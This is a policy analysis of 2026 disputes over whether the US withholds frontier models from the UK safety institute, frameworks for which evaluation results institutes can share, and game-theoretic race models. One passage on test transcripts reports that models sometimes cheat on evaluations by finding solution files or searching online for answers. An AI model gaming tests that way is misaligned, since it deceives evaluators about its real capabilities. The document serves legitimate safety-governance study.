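A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried it out. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter of 26 June to the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's public findings had warned American businesses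 about security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models.

Reports on Chinese models continued, and NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Chinese companies released between June and August. It lists no comparable report on an unreleased American model after the joint test that the American and British institutes ran in late 2024. The pause may therefore have covered only American models, or officials may have lifted it quietly. Either way, allies had learned little about American models from CAISI's public reports even before June, and the classified process gave them another reason to expect little information.

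### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

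In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had revealed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also said the British institute had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Under the directive's wording, these British testers were foreign persons like any others.

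Lutnick relaxed the rule in two steps. On 26 June he exempted "certain trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that run critical infrastructure. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that on 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". DW reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them before others found them. Fable 5 returned worldwide, but the government cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Allies therefore still had no access to the stronger model after the formal ban ended.

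### September and October

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners in Project Glasswing, and said it was available only to American organisations for now. It promised to work with the US government to reach "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". The *Financial Times* reported that the British institute had not received the model before launch, although comparable American bodies had. The newspaper said this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute. Anthropic did not explain why. A British government spokesperson avoided criticising the company, and pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

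On 24 September *Politico* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, Cairncross's office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", Stan reported. A British official confirmed the request the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If Kelly is right, the British would have lost early access to the models but could have used them as ordinary customers by the time the request became public.

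Accounts of the Mythos 5.1 decision conflict. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. But Anthropic launched it more than three weeks before *Politico* reported any request, and *Politico* described a request that companies could refuse, not an order. An anonymous official told *Politico* that the policy was consistent. That would fit with the early test of GPT-6 Astra if American agencies had already finished with that model, but no public account reports that they had.

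On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the administration had dropped the request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The administration and the two companies did not immediately answer questions from Reuters, whose account *The Straits Times* carried, and nobody has said publicly why the administration dropped the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The British had gone without Mythos 5.1 for 40 days by then.

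Withdrawing the request allowed companies to share models but did not oblige them to. The institute did get access before the next launch. Its December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model that Britain had missed.

| Model | Launch | What the British institute got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Tested it and published results on 13 April |
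| Claude Fable 5 | June | Tested its safeguards before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Tested it before launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Nothing before launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly had to wait for American tests |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Tested a pre-release version |

On 13 October, two days after the reversal, Britain and Canada renewed their AI partnership from May 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) covers common security standards, closer technical cooperation and more information sharing. The institutes will hold regular exchanges on what the strongest models can do and how to test them, and will explore lending each other staff and coordinating tests. The governments promise to share information "through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive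 reporting". The dispute probably did not cause the renewal, since Kendall had already named Canada as a partner in April.

### What an access agreement is worth

A safety institute usually gets models through a written understanding with the developer. The British government signs some of these for its institute. UK AISI lists memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, each of which includes a commitment to work with the institute, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. In the United States, the standards agency NIST signs for CAISI. Some companies deal with both countries. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, for example, announced agreements with both CAISI and UK AISI.

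A memorandum of understanding normally records the parties' intentions and is not enforceable in court. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only new legislation could grant it. CAISI also depends on voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title uses the name the centre adopted later in 2026, gives it the task of arranging these agreements and leading unclassified tests.

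The agreements protect developers' secrets more firmly than testers' access. Trump's order made early access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property rules, limits on use and disclosure, and precautions against disloyal staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. An institute bound by such terms may need the company's permission to warn its partners, and also the government's if the finding came from the classified process.

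Either party can stop cooperating, and the US government can also stop a company from cooperating with somebody else. It can ask the company to stop, as it did in September, or send an "is-informed" letter, as it did in June, telling the company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the letter to Anthropic had gone out without a review by other departments and that the law did not require one. He said that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary scheme, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who had analysed the risk, Kessler said that this was CAISI's responsibility. He did not say that CAISI had recommended the controls, but partners in the Network might reasonably wonder whether their American colleagues' assessments could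 be used to cut off their access.

The legal basis for the letter is shaky. Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. One is a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used that rule to demand licences for every foreigner.

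The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. When a tester in London queries a model running in California, the parameters never leave California, and the department had held in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress has been considering a bill that would extend the department's authority to remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that authority now. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. If the courts or Congress settled the question in the department's favour, an official could stop nearly all foreign testing of closed American models with a letter.

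Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had much more reason in September to comply with the White House than with Britain. Ignoring a memorandum with Britain would lose them some goodwill, while ignoring the White House, even if it made no threat, risked another letter like the one that had shut down two of Anthropic's products for more than two weeks.

### The American case for going first

The security argument rests on what the models can do. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, against the best American ones (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, the American models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, a job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. They were also tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser,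 and in about 20 cases they gained the ability to run any command. Trump's June order had given agencies 30 days to make defending their own systems a priority.

Keeping the model within a small group also limits leaks, but testers who work through an interface never hold the model itself. The companies do, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the British institute, said in October that they lacked security "that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models". If Irving is right, withholding a model from Britain removes one of the smaller risks.

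Others think the United States has no duty to share. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset. In that view, a group of foreign institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. CAISI's published tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". McBride thought any British strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious".

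### The allied case against it

The argument for securing one's own systems first also applies to Britain. According to Butcher's summary of press reports, the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ had warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists could use AI to attack sensitive infrastructure. The government planned to use frontier models to defend its own departments. If a dangerous model leaked from an American company, British hospitals would be exposed on the same day as American ones and would be less prepared.

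The timing also goes beyond what the order provides. The order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer releases it to trusted partners. That period ended once Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations on 1 September, yet the British institute was still waiting for access after private companies had it.

The delay also prevented some useful safety work. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said the British institute had more overall capacity than CAISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, which developers could then fix. Delaying its access until the American review ends might do little harm if that review were quick and the company then waited for British results before launching, but the order doesn't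 require the company to wait.

Critics on both sides of the Atlantic also objected to how officials made these decisions. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration was making major policy in private letters to individual companies. Allies have even less chance to object, since they may learn of such a letter from a newspaper.

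Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary system. An institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", he wrote, and governments should make independent testing compulsory. A British law could require tests before a company sold a model in Britain, but it would do less about a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first offered only to Americans. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute should also do useful work that does not depend on early access, such as helping to set the requirements for British firms that test models for critical uses, or researching verification methods.

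### What the dispute means for the four answers

These events offer some encouragement to those who think cooperation can survive spying. Britain and the United States published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about three weeks after Lutnick withdrew the June controls, and early access to Anthropic's models resumed within months. After 1946, Britain waited nearly twelve years for full nuclear sharing. The main difference is that Congress had written the 1946 refusal into law, whereas in September 2026 officials had only made a request, which they could drop without a vote. But these disputes were over priority, between governments that still trusted each other's security services, and a dispute over theft might take longer to settle.

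Restraint in spying would not have helped Britain. Even if it had promised never to spy on an American company or institute, and had kept the promise, the official would have had the same reason to make it wait. The two countries' intelligence services already trusted each other as much as any two states' services do. Britain therefore had the trust that advocates of restraint say must come before sharing, and that was not enough to get it the model.

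The policy of withholding models from allies got a brief trial, with mixed results. The United States had its head start, but there is no public evidence of what it fixed in that time or whether British testers would have hindered the work. Britain had the kind of motive to spy that Adebahr describes. No evidence has emerged that it did so, and lobbying was an easier option.

Better secrecy does not solve one problem for advocates of protection, which is that a shared vault can only guard what members put into it. In 2026 the strongest models and many of the findings about them belonged to American companies and agencies. Trump's classified benchmarking process resembles a vault, but it is national, and the NSA's director has the main say over what goes into it. Kimi K3 was easier to test together because Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that made it, was about to publish the parameters and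 neither government could stop the other from examining them.

Britain and Canada got narrower protection by sending sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, which already has rules and secure systems for secrets. The Network's six members outside the Five Eyes would see such a report only if the sender shared it with them separately.

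## Which safety results can be pooled

Britain and Canada chose a channel for sensitive reports that the Five Eyes can use and other members can't. An institute can also sort its results and share the harmless ones with every partner. To identify them, it can assume that each member passes everything it receives to its own intelligence service, and consider what the service could do with each result. The assumption is harsh, but it spares members from judging one another's honesty, and some institutes do work closely with such services. A service might use a result to break into foreign computers, give it to a domestic competitor of the developer, or lose it to a hostile service through poor security. A result that would do no harm in any of these cases is safe to pool.

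### Two tests for each piece of information

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a way to decide what the British and American institutes should give the rest of the Network. Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, chose those two because leading AI companies operate in their countries, so they have more to share than their partners. Under this method, an institute first asks whether sharing the information would build trust, help other institutes do better work, or bring members closer to agreement. If so, it checks whether the information includes anything proprietary or sensitive, such as a company's trade secrets, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or harm national security.

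An institute that answers no to both questions shares the information with the whole Network. If either answer is clearly yes, the institute withholds the information from the Network for now but might still share it with a trusted ally. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute decides case by case, according to its own country's priorities.

Five kinds of information pass both tests, and Thurnherr calls them "no brainers". They are lessons about how to set up and run an institute, standards for evaluations, standards for estimating risk, software for running tests, and definitions of what counts as an AI incident. An intelligence service would gain almost nothing from any of them.

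The middle tier, the "gray area", also has five kinds of information: early research findings, forecasts of what models will be able to do, detailed evaluation methods, and the results of tests on released models, which Thurnherr counts as two kinds depending on whether the institute ran the tests before or after release. A detailed method may include the techniques that bring out a dangerous ability. A risk estimate could show a criminal which kind of misuse is worth trying. Detailed results can annoy a developer even when the model is already on sale.

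Thurnherr would keep four kinds of "high trust" information out of the Network: reports of cyber attacks on AI companies, test results on unreleased models, access to those models, and proprietary information such as parameters, training data and knowledge of how a company develops its models. A detailed report of an attack would show a thief where the company was weak, but Thurnherr thought a less detailed version might be fit to share.

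The first test protects companies more than governments, and institutes need it because developers give them most of their access voluntarily. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, warned that developers might be less willing to sign testing agreements if they knew the results would be shared widely. A developer that found its secrets in the hands of a foreign intelligence service would have a much stronger reason to stop giving access.

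Thurnherr's second test concerns leaks, which become more likely with every new recipient. If the institute assumes that each member tells its intelligence service everything, it can treat a leak as certain and only has to judge how much harm it would do. This settles some gray cases. A forecast of what models will do next year is fairly harmless, because intelligence services can make their own. A detailed method for getting a model to write attack software is much more useful to them and should be kept secret. Thurnherr called for finer categories like these and said that some evaluation results would be far more sensitive than others.

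### Ratings made for rivals

Where Thurnherr sorted information, Bucknall and colleagues sorted joint activities, rating four subjects against four risks.

| Subject | Makes AI more powerful everywhere | Helps the partner catch up or pull ahead | Exposes other secrets | Lets the partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Unlikely, though some methods could uncover abilities that the developer had missed | Avoidable if the claims cover only what all parties already know | A real concern: inspectors in a data centre might learn about its hardware and security | A partner could hide a flaw and use it to fake compliance |
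| Protocols and best practice | Unlikely | Minimal | Avoidable by keeping off sensitive subjects | No direct way, though states push standards that favour them |
| Infrastructure | Possible, but the extra effect may be small | Possible, but partners using the same system could notice | Depends on what it is; test software reveals little | Particularly exposed to misuse and hidden backdoors |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase a hard test | Yes, if partners share elicitation methods | Yes for hacking, not for false or biased answers | Little from shared questions, more from access to models |

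The two frameworks rate infrastructure differently because they use the word for different things. Thurnherr, who puts it in the safest tier, means software for running tests. Bucknall and colleagues, who rate it as one of the harder subjects, include shared computing clusters, which a partner could use to build something dangerous. They name the British institute's Inspect software and Singapore's equivalent, Project Moonshot, as tools that probably reveal no secrets. Both frameworks treat elicitation methods as the sensitive part of evaluations. Thurnherr was also one of Bucknall's co-authors, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

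Those ratings assume that the partner is a rival. An ally seems less likely to sabotage a shared tool, though Crypto AG's machines show that it is possible. The risk of helping a competitor is harder to dismiss, since Canada and France have AI companies that would like to catch up with the American ones. Allies may have less reason than rivals to misuse what they learn about each other, but they have more opportunities to learn it because they exchange staff and test models together.

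The ratings also leave out the benefits. Hacking tests come out as sensitive, but they are also the tests whose results partners most want.

### What the members have pooled

The Network has already gone beyond Thurnherr's safest tier. In the 2025 exercise on agents, France and Kenya wrote new tasks and simulated tools for the common set, and six members translated the tests into their own languages. For the hacking part, members also shared transcripts, the full records of what the models did. UK AISI lists Canada, Kenya and South Korea, which did not run the tests, among those that analysed the transcripts. Transcripts are usually among the most sensitive material a test produces, but these came from open models and public problems.

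The part on leaks and fraud used a closed model and an open one. The members published the results under the names "Model A" and "Model B", so readers could learn how the tests worked but not whose product had failed. This protects the developer but makes the results less useful to partners, because a government can't warn its hospitals about an unsafe agent without knowing which one it is.

The main pooled product of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the guidance for independent evaluators that its members finished in July 2026. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests in which software, often another language model, marks the answers.

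Evaluators should first decide what they want to measure, then check that an existing set of questions measures it. They should divide the questions into three separate groups. They use the first, perhaps two to five questions, to see how the model behaves. They use the second, typically 70 to 80 per cent of the total, to try out prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent unseen for the final score, because adjusting prompts on those questions could make the model look better than it is.

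The guidance also says evaluators should keep the full logs, along with the model's version, the settings and the code that ran the test. They should record every change they made to a prompt, why they made it and what happened, including any attempt to get past the model's safeguards. They should also check the automatic marking against human judgement on a sample of answers. An intelligence service would gain little from this advice, which anyone can read. The advice helps members compare results, because an institute in Tokyo can better interpret a score from Nairobi if both tested in the same way.

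The members left out tests of safeguards, tests of agents, studies of how much a model helps people do a task, and advice on building new tests. They pointed to existing guidance on some of these subjects and said they might cover such areas later. They did not cite secrecy as a reason. UK AISI says agents will get particular attention next. That will be a harder test of what members will pool, because advice on getting the most out of an agent can also help someone attack a computer network.

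Canada's institute would let members share more. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's industry department (ISED) published in the Network's series, recommends different levels of detail for three audiences. The public would get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments would get more sensitive material, and developers might need everything, including the weaknesses. An institute could describe how it wrote and checked dangerous test questions, and perhaps offer invented examples. It could securely send Network members results that document ways past a model's safeguards.

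Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for testing national security risks might be best shared only among institutes that have suitable security and whose countries already exchange intelligence. Within the Network, the clearest such group is the four members that belong to the Five Eyes. Limiting sharing in this way makes a leak to outsiders less likely, but it does not stop a recipient's own intelligence service from using the method. The group includes the United States and the United Kingdom, and few intelligence services could make better use of a new way to attack a computer than the NSA and GCHQ. Existing intelligence ties are therefore a poor guide to who should receive the material if the worry is spying by members.

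### Dividing a report on a model's hacking ability

Deciding whether to share a report is easier part by part. Suppose an institute has tested how well a closed model can attack computer networks. Its report might contain a headline score, the test design, the elicitation method, the transcripts, unpatched software flaws, and weaknesses in the model's safeguards.

The headline score is the easiest part to share. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that the model succeeded in 73 per cent of expert-level hacking problems. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 22 of 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. An intelligence service would learn from this which model was worth stealing or renting, but not how to attack anything. Before a model's launch, though, competitors would learn from its score how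 strong a product they will face, and they might hurry as a result. So the developer and the institutes testing the model would see the score first, and everyone else could see it after the developer announced the model.

A shared score should also come with an explanation of what it measured. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. A partner that received the score without knowing this might take the wrong precautions.

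An institute can therefore share an outline of the test's design along with the score. For Mythos Preview, the British institute published the general stages of the simulated attack, the amount of text that the model could process, and the fact that the network had no active defenders, but it withheld the solutions. An intelligence service that obtained the exact tasks could give them to a developer in its own country, which could train its model to pass them or, if it wanted the model to look safe, to fail them. ISED therefore advises evaluators to withhold a large share of their test questions, and considers the Network's members well suited to holding them.

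Tasks stop being sensitive in this way once the institute retires them. The British institute built harder simulations after Mythos Preview completed its first, and consulted the National Cyber Security Centre about them. It could eventually give partners the old ones for practice, provided nobody could use the solutions against real systems. But partners should not all rely on one set. Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture", and a single leaked set would then spoil everybody's tests.

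General advice on elicitation is already public in the Network's guidance. The sensitive part is the specific combination of prompts, tools and repeated attempts that made this model better at hacking. An intelligence service with access to the same model could use that method the next day, while an institute without access has little need to see it because it can't test the model. It therefore makes most sense to share the method with the developer and the other institutes testing that model. Once newer models do as well without it, the method loses most of its value and could be shared with everyone. A technique that works on many models will stay sensitive for longer.

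Transcripts are the hardest results to divide into what can be shared and what cannot. They record what the evaluators typed, what the model did, and often the model's written reasoning, which a developer may regard as a trade secret. Partners have good reason to want transcripts, because models sometimes cheat on tests and a partner that sees only the score cannot tell whether that happened. The Network's guidance mentions models that find solution files left in the test environment or search for the answers online.

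But a transcript also contains the elicitation method and any flaws that the model found, so it stays sensitive as long as any line in it does. An institute could instead report how often the model succeeded at each step, how often it failed for each reason, and how many attempts the reviewers threw out for cheating. Techniques for comparing findings in private could eventually let a partner check more. For now, institutes should share full transcripts of a closed model only with institutes that are testing the same model, and only if the developer agrees.

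A test can also turn up flaws in real software. The British institute did not plant a way into the hardened network, but the two OpenAI models broke in by routes it had not intended. Transcripts of such tests could describe weaknesses in products that hospitals and banks use. An intelligence service that learned of a flaw might say nothing, as the Swiss did when they learned about the weak cipher machines, and could exploit it until the software's maintainers fixed it. The maintainers should therefore learn of any flaw before the transcripts are shared.

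Everyone else needs the details only after a fix, and waiting longer gives users time to install it. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of sharing the details publicly with defenders after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch. Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing describes the software industry's usual practice as disclosing flaws 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.

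A flaw may still be dangerous when its disclosure deadline passes. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling the company. Still, an institute that released details at the deadline, whether or not a patch existed, could help attackers. If it waited for every fix, it might never release some details, and maintainers would feel less pressure to act. A sensible compromise is to tell partners early which product needs attention and give them the technical details after the patch.

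An institute that finds a weakness in a model's safeguards should tell the developer immediately, since the company that runs a closed model can fix it for all its customers at once. Other institutes testing the same model may also need the details to check that the fix works. The remaining members can wait until the fix has been checked, and perhaps longer, because the same trick may work on other companies' models. If the model is open-weight, they should never get the details, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded. The institute can still tell partners that the safeguards are weak without explaining how to defeat them.

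### When holding back does harm

The main objection to this caution is that partners cannot defend themselves against dangers they have not heard about. Project Glasswing ran into this problem. Anthropic at first required the companies using Mythos Preview to keep their findings inside the programme. In May 2026, according to Quartz (2026), it let them tell regulators, industry groups, software maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure standards. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for such a change because the programme excluded most of them. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says lawmakers in Washington had also worried that limits on disclosure would hinder wider defence efforts.

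Anthropic kept its condition about responsible disclosure, so the episode supports sharing some findings and withholding others more than publishing them all. Defenders often need less information than attackers. A hospital has to know which software to update and how urgently, but it doesn't need to know exactly where the flaw is, as an attacker does. Every member could follow the basic precautions recommended in the British report on Mythos Preview, such as regular updates and careful control of who can log in, without seeing a transcript.

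Division helps less when there is no patch yet or the danger comes from a model that is about to launch. Thurnherr would not share results on an unreleased model with the Network at all. But a one-sentence warning that the model can help a novice make a weapon contains no method. An intelligence service could do little with it except try to get hold of the model, which it may want to do anyway. Partners could use the warning to alert their health services and question the developer. If release is only days away, telling every member seems worth the risk. An institute's agreement with the developer might forbid this, so the two should settle the wording of such warnings before testing starts.

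Pieces of information that are harmless separately may also be harmful together, and Thurnherr's method judges them one at a time. One report might identify the best model for hacking, another how much text it must process to succeed, and a third which settings work best. An intelligence service that already knew a way past the safeguards would then have most of what it needed. ISED recommends working out what recipients could infer before sharing anything about safeguards. An institute could do this by giving everything already released to a colleague who had not worked on the test and asking them to deduce what was withheld. This check would miss whatever the partner's intelligence service had collected elsewhere, so the institute should share less than the check suggests is safe.

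The categories go out of date as models improve. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 the British institute estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models soon exceeded even that rate. At that pace, hacking ability would double more than twice between annual reviews of an institute's rules. Thurnherr expected the framework to need frequent changes, partly because Britain and the United States might lose their advantage in information. The White House's request in September showed how quickly Britain could lose some of that advantage.

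The same type of result can become more or less sensitive over time. No model could complete the British institute's expert-level problems before April 2025, so earlier transcripts contain only failed attempts. A transcript of Mythos Preview on the same problems may contain a working solution. An institute that had listed "transcripts of hacking tests" as shareable in 2024 would have needed to remove them. Conditions for sharing, such as the release of a model, the repair of a flaw or the retirement of a test, are therefore more useful than fixed labels. Stating the condition at the start also keeps a delay from becoming an unannounced refusal, which partners could suspect after officials reportedly paused CAISI's public reports in June.

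An institute can share a delayed result at any time but cannot take back one it has pooled, so the table puts doubtful cases in the more cautious group.

| What to do | Kind of result | Who sees it first | What changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | Testing standards, incident definitions, lessons on running an institute, open test software, general advice on elicitation | All members, and usually the public | Advice that starts to cover specific dangerous abilities |
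| Pool | Scores and outlines of tests on released models; full results on open models with public problems | All members | A new flaw or a dangerous method in the results |
| Delay | Scores of unreleased models | The developer and institutes testing the same model | The model's announcement or release |
| Delay | The exact tasks in a test | The institute that wrote them | Retirement of the test, unless the tasks or solutions are dangerous in themselves |
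| Delay | Unpatched software flaws | The software's maintainers | A patch, and time for users to install it |
| Delay | Safeguard weaknesses in a closed model | The developer | A correction, including in other models that share the weakness |
| Share bilaterally | Elicitation methods for a particular model | The developer and institutes testing the same model | Newer models that do as well without the method |
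| Share bilaterally | Transcripts of tests on closed models | Institutes testing the same model, if the developer agrees | The end of secrecy for everything in them |
| Share bilaterally | A short warning that an unreleased model is dangerous | The closest partners | An imminent release, when every member should hear |
| Withhold | Parameters, training data and development methods | The developer, and its own country's institute where a test requires it | Publication by the developer |
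| Withhold | Reports of break-ins at AI companies | The company and its government's cyber defenders | Repair of the weakness; a summary could go out sooner |
| Withhold | Test questions that contain instructions for weapons; ways past the safeguards of open models | A few vetted specialists who need them | Probably nothing |

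## Whether knowing a partner's progress makes AI development safer

An institute that delays publishing an unreleased model's score does so partly because competitors might hurry when they see it. Baker, by contrast, expected knowledge to calm states, because a state that secretly checked on a partner and found it honest would trust it more. Together, mathematical models of both effects suggest that learning whether a partner is keeping a promise tends to make everyone safer, while learning that a partner is only slightly ahead or behind can make everyone take more risks.

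### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

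A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

The maximum ability, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning all precautions always adds 1 point to a team's score, which is half the range of ability if μ is 2 and twice the range if μ is 0.5.

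The model has three versions, which differ in what the teams know. With two teams, the winner's safety level is as follows, up to a limit of 1.

| Condition | What each team knows | Winner's safety level |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nobody's capability, including its own | μ ÷ 2e |
| Private information | Its own capability, x | x ÷ (1 + e) |
| Public information | Both capabilities | The gap between them ÷ e |

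With private information, a more capable team takes more care because it is probably already ahead. With public information, the leader has to avoid tempting the weaker team to gamble. Suppose the leader chooses a safety level of s. The weaker team can overtake only by cutting its own safety, and therefore its chance of success, to just below s minus the capability gap. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e) × s from the leader's success. Gambling is better for the weaker team once s exceeds the gap divided by e, so the leader sets s no higher than that.

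The table shows the chance of disaster for three pairs of teams when enmity is 1 and μ is 2.

| Capabilities of the two teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.3 | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the first row, the stronger team's best safety level is 0.75 when it knows only its own capability. Once both teams learn that the gap is 0.2, the stronger team cuts its safety to 0.2. In the second row, learning the gap instead lets the stronger team be completely safe, because the weaker team is too far behind for a gamble to be worthwhile.

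Public information is worse on average because close races are common. In about half of all pairs of teams, the gap is below 0.6 and the winner accepts a risk of more than 40 per cent. With private information, the winner takes that much risk only if both teams have capabilities below 1.2, which happens in 36 per cent of pairs. The difference grows as ability matters more, and when μ is 4 the average risk is 8 per cent with private information and 23 per cent with public information.

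Public information can become safer than private information when the teams dislike each other less. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the average risk is 67 per cent with public information and 78 per cent with private information. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level, up to the limit of 1, when the gap is known, but raises it by only a third when it isn't. The teams still take large risks in this example because risk-taking matters much more than ability.

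Having no information is the safest condition in both examples, but it is no longer possible because developers constantly test their own models. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to that condition, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Governments can now choose only between private and public information, and both spying and open sharing move them towards public information.

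The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams, enmity at 1 and μ at 2, the risk is 60 per cent when teams have no information and about 67 per cent in each of the other conditions.

### When the leader can lose

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the outcome partly a matter of luck. Two states race for a dangerous military technology, with the same choice between safety and speed. The chance that the first state wins is

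exp(m × k₁) ÷ [exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂)]

where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores and m is the race's "decisiveness", a measure of how reliably a lead brings victory. A lead of 0.2 points gives a 55 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6, and 98 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the better score wins for certain, as Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little. In the case they plotted, with enmity at 0.9, public information became more dangerous once decisiveness (m) passed about 6. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains a state little even in a close race, so two states that know they are level can both be careful. With private information, the danger comes mainly from states that know they are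 weak and gamble in case they are behind. With public information, some of these states can see that a gamble is pointless.

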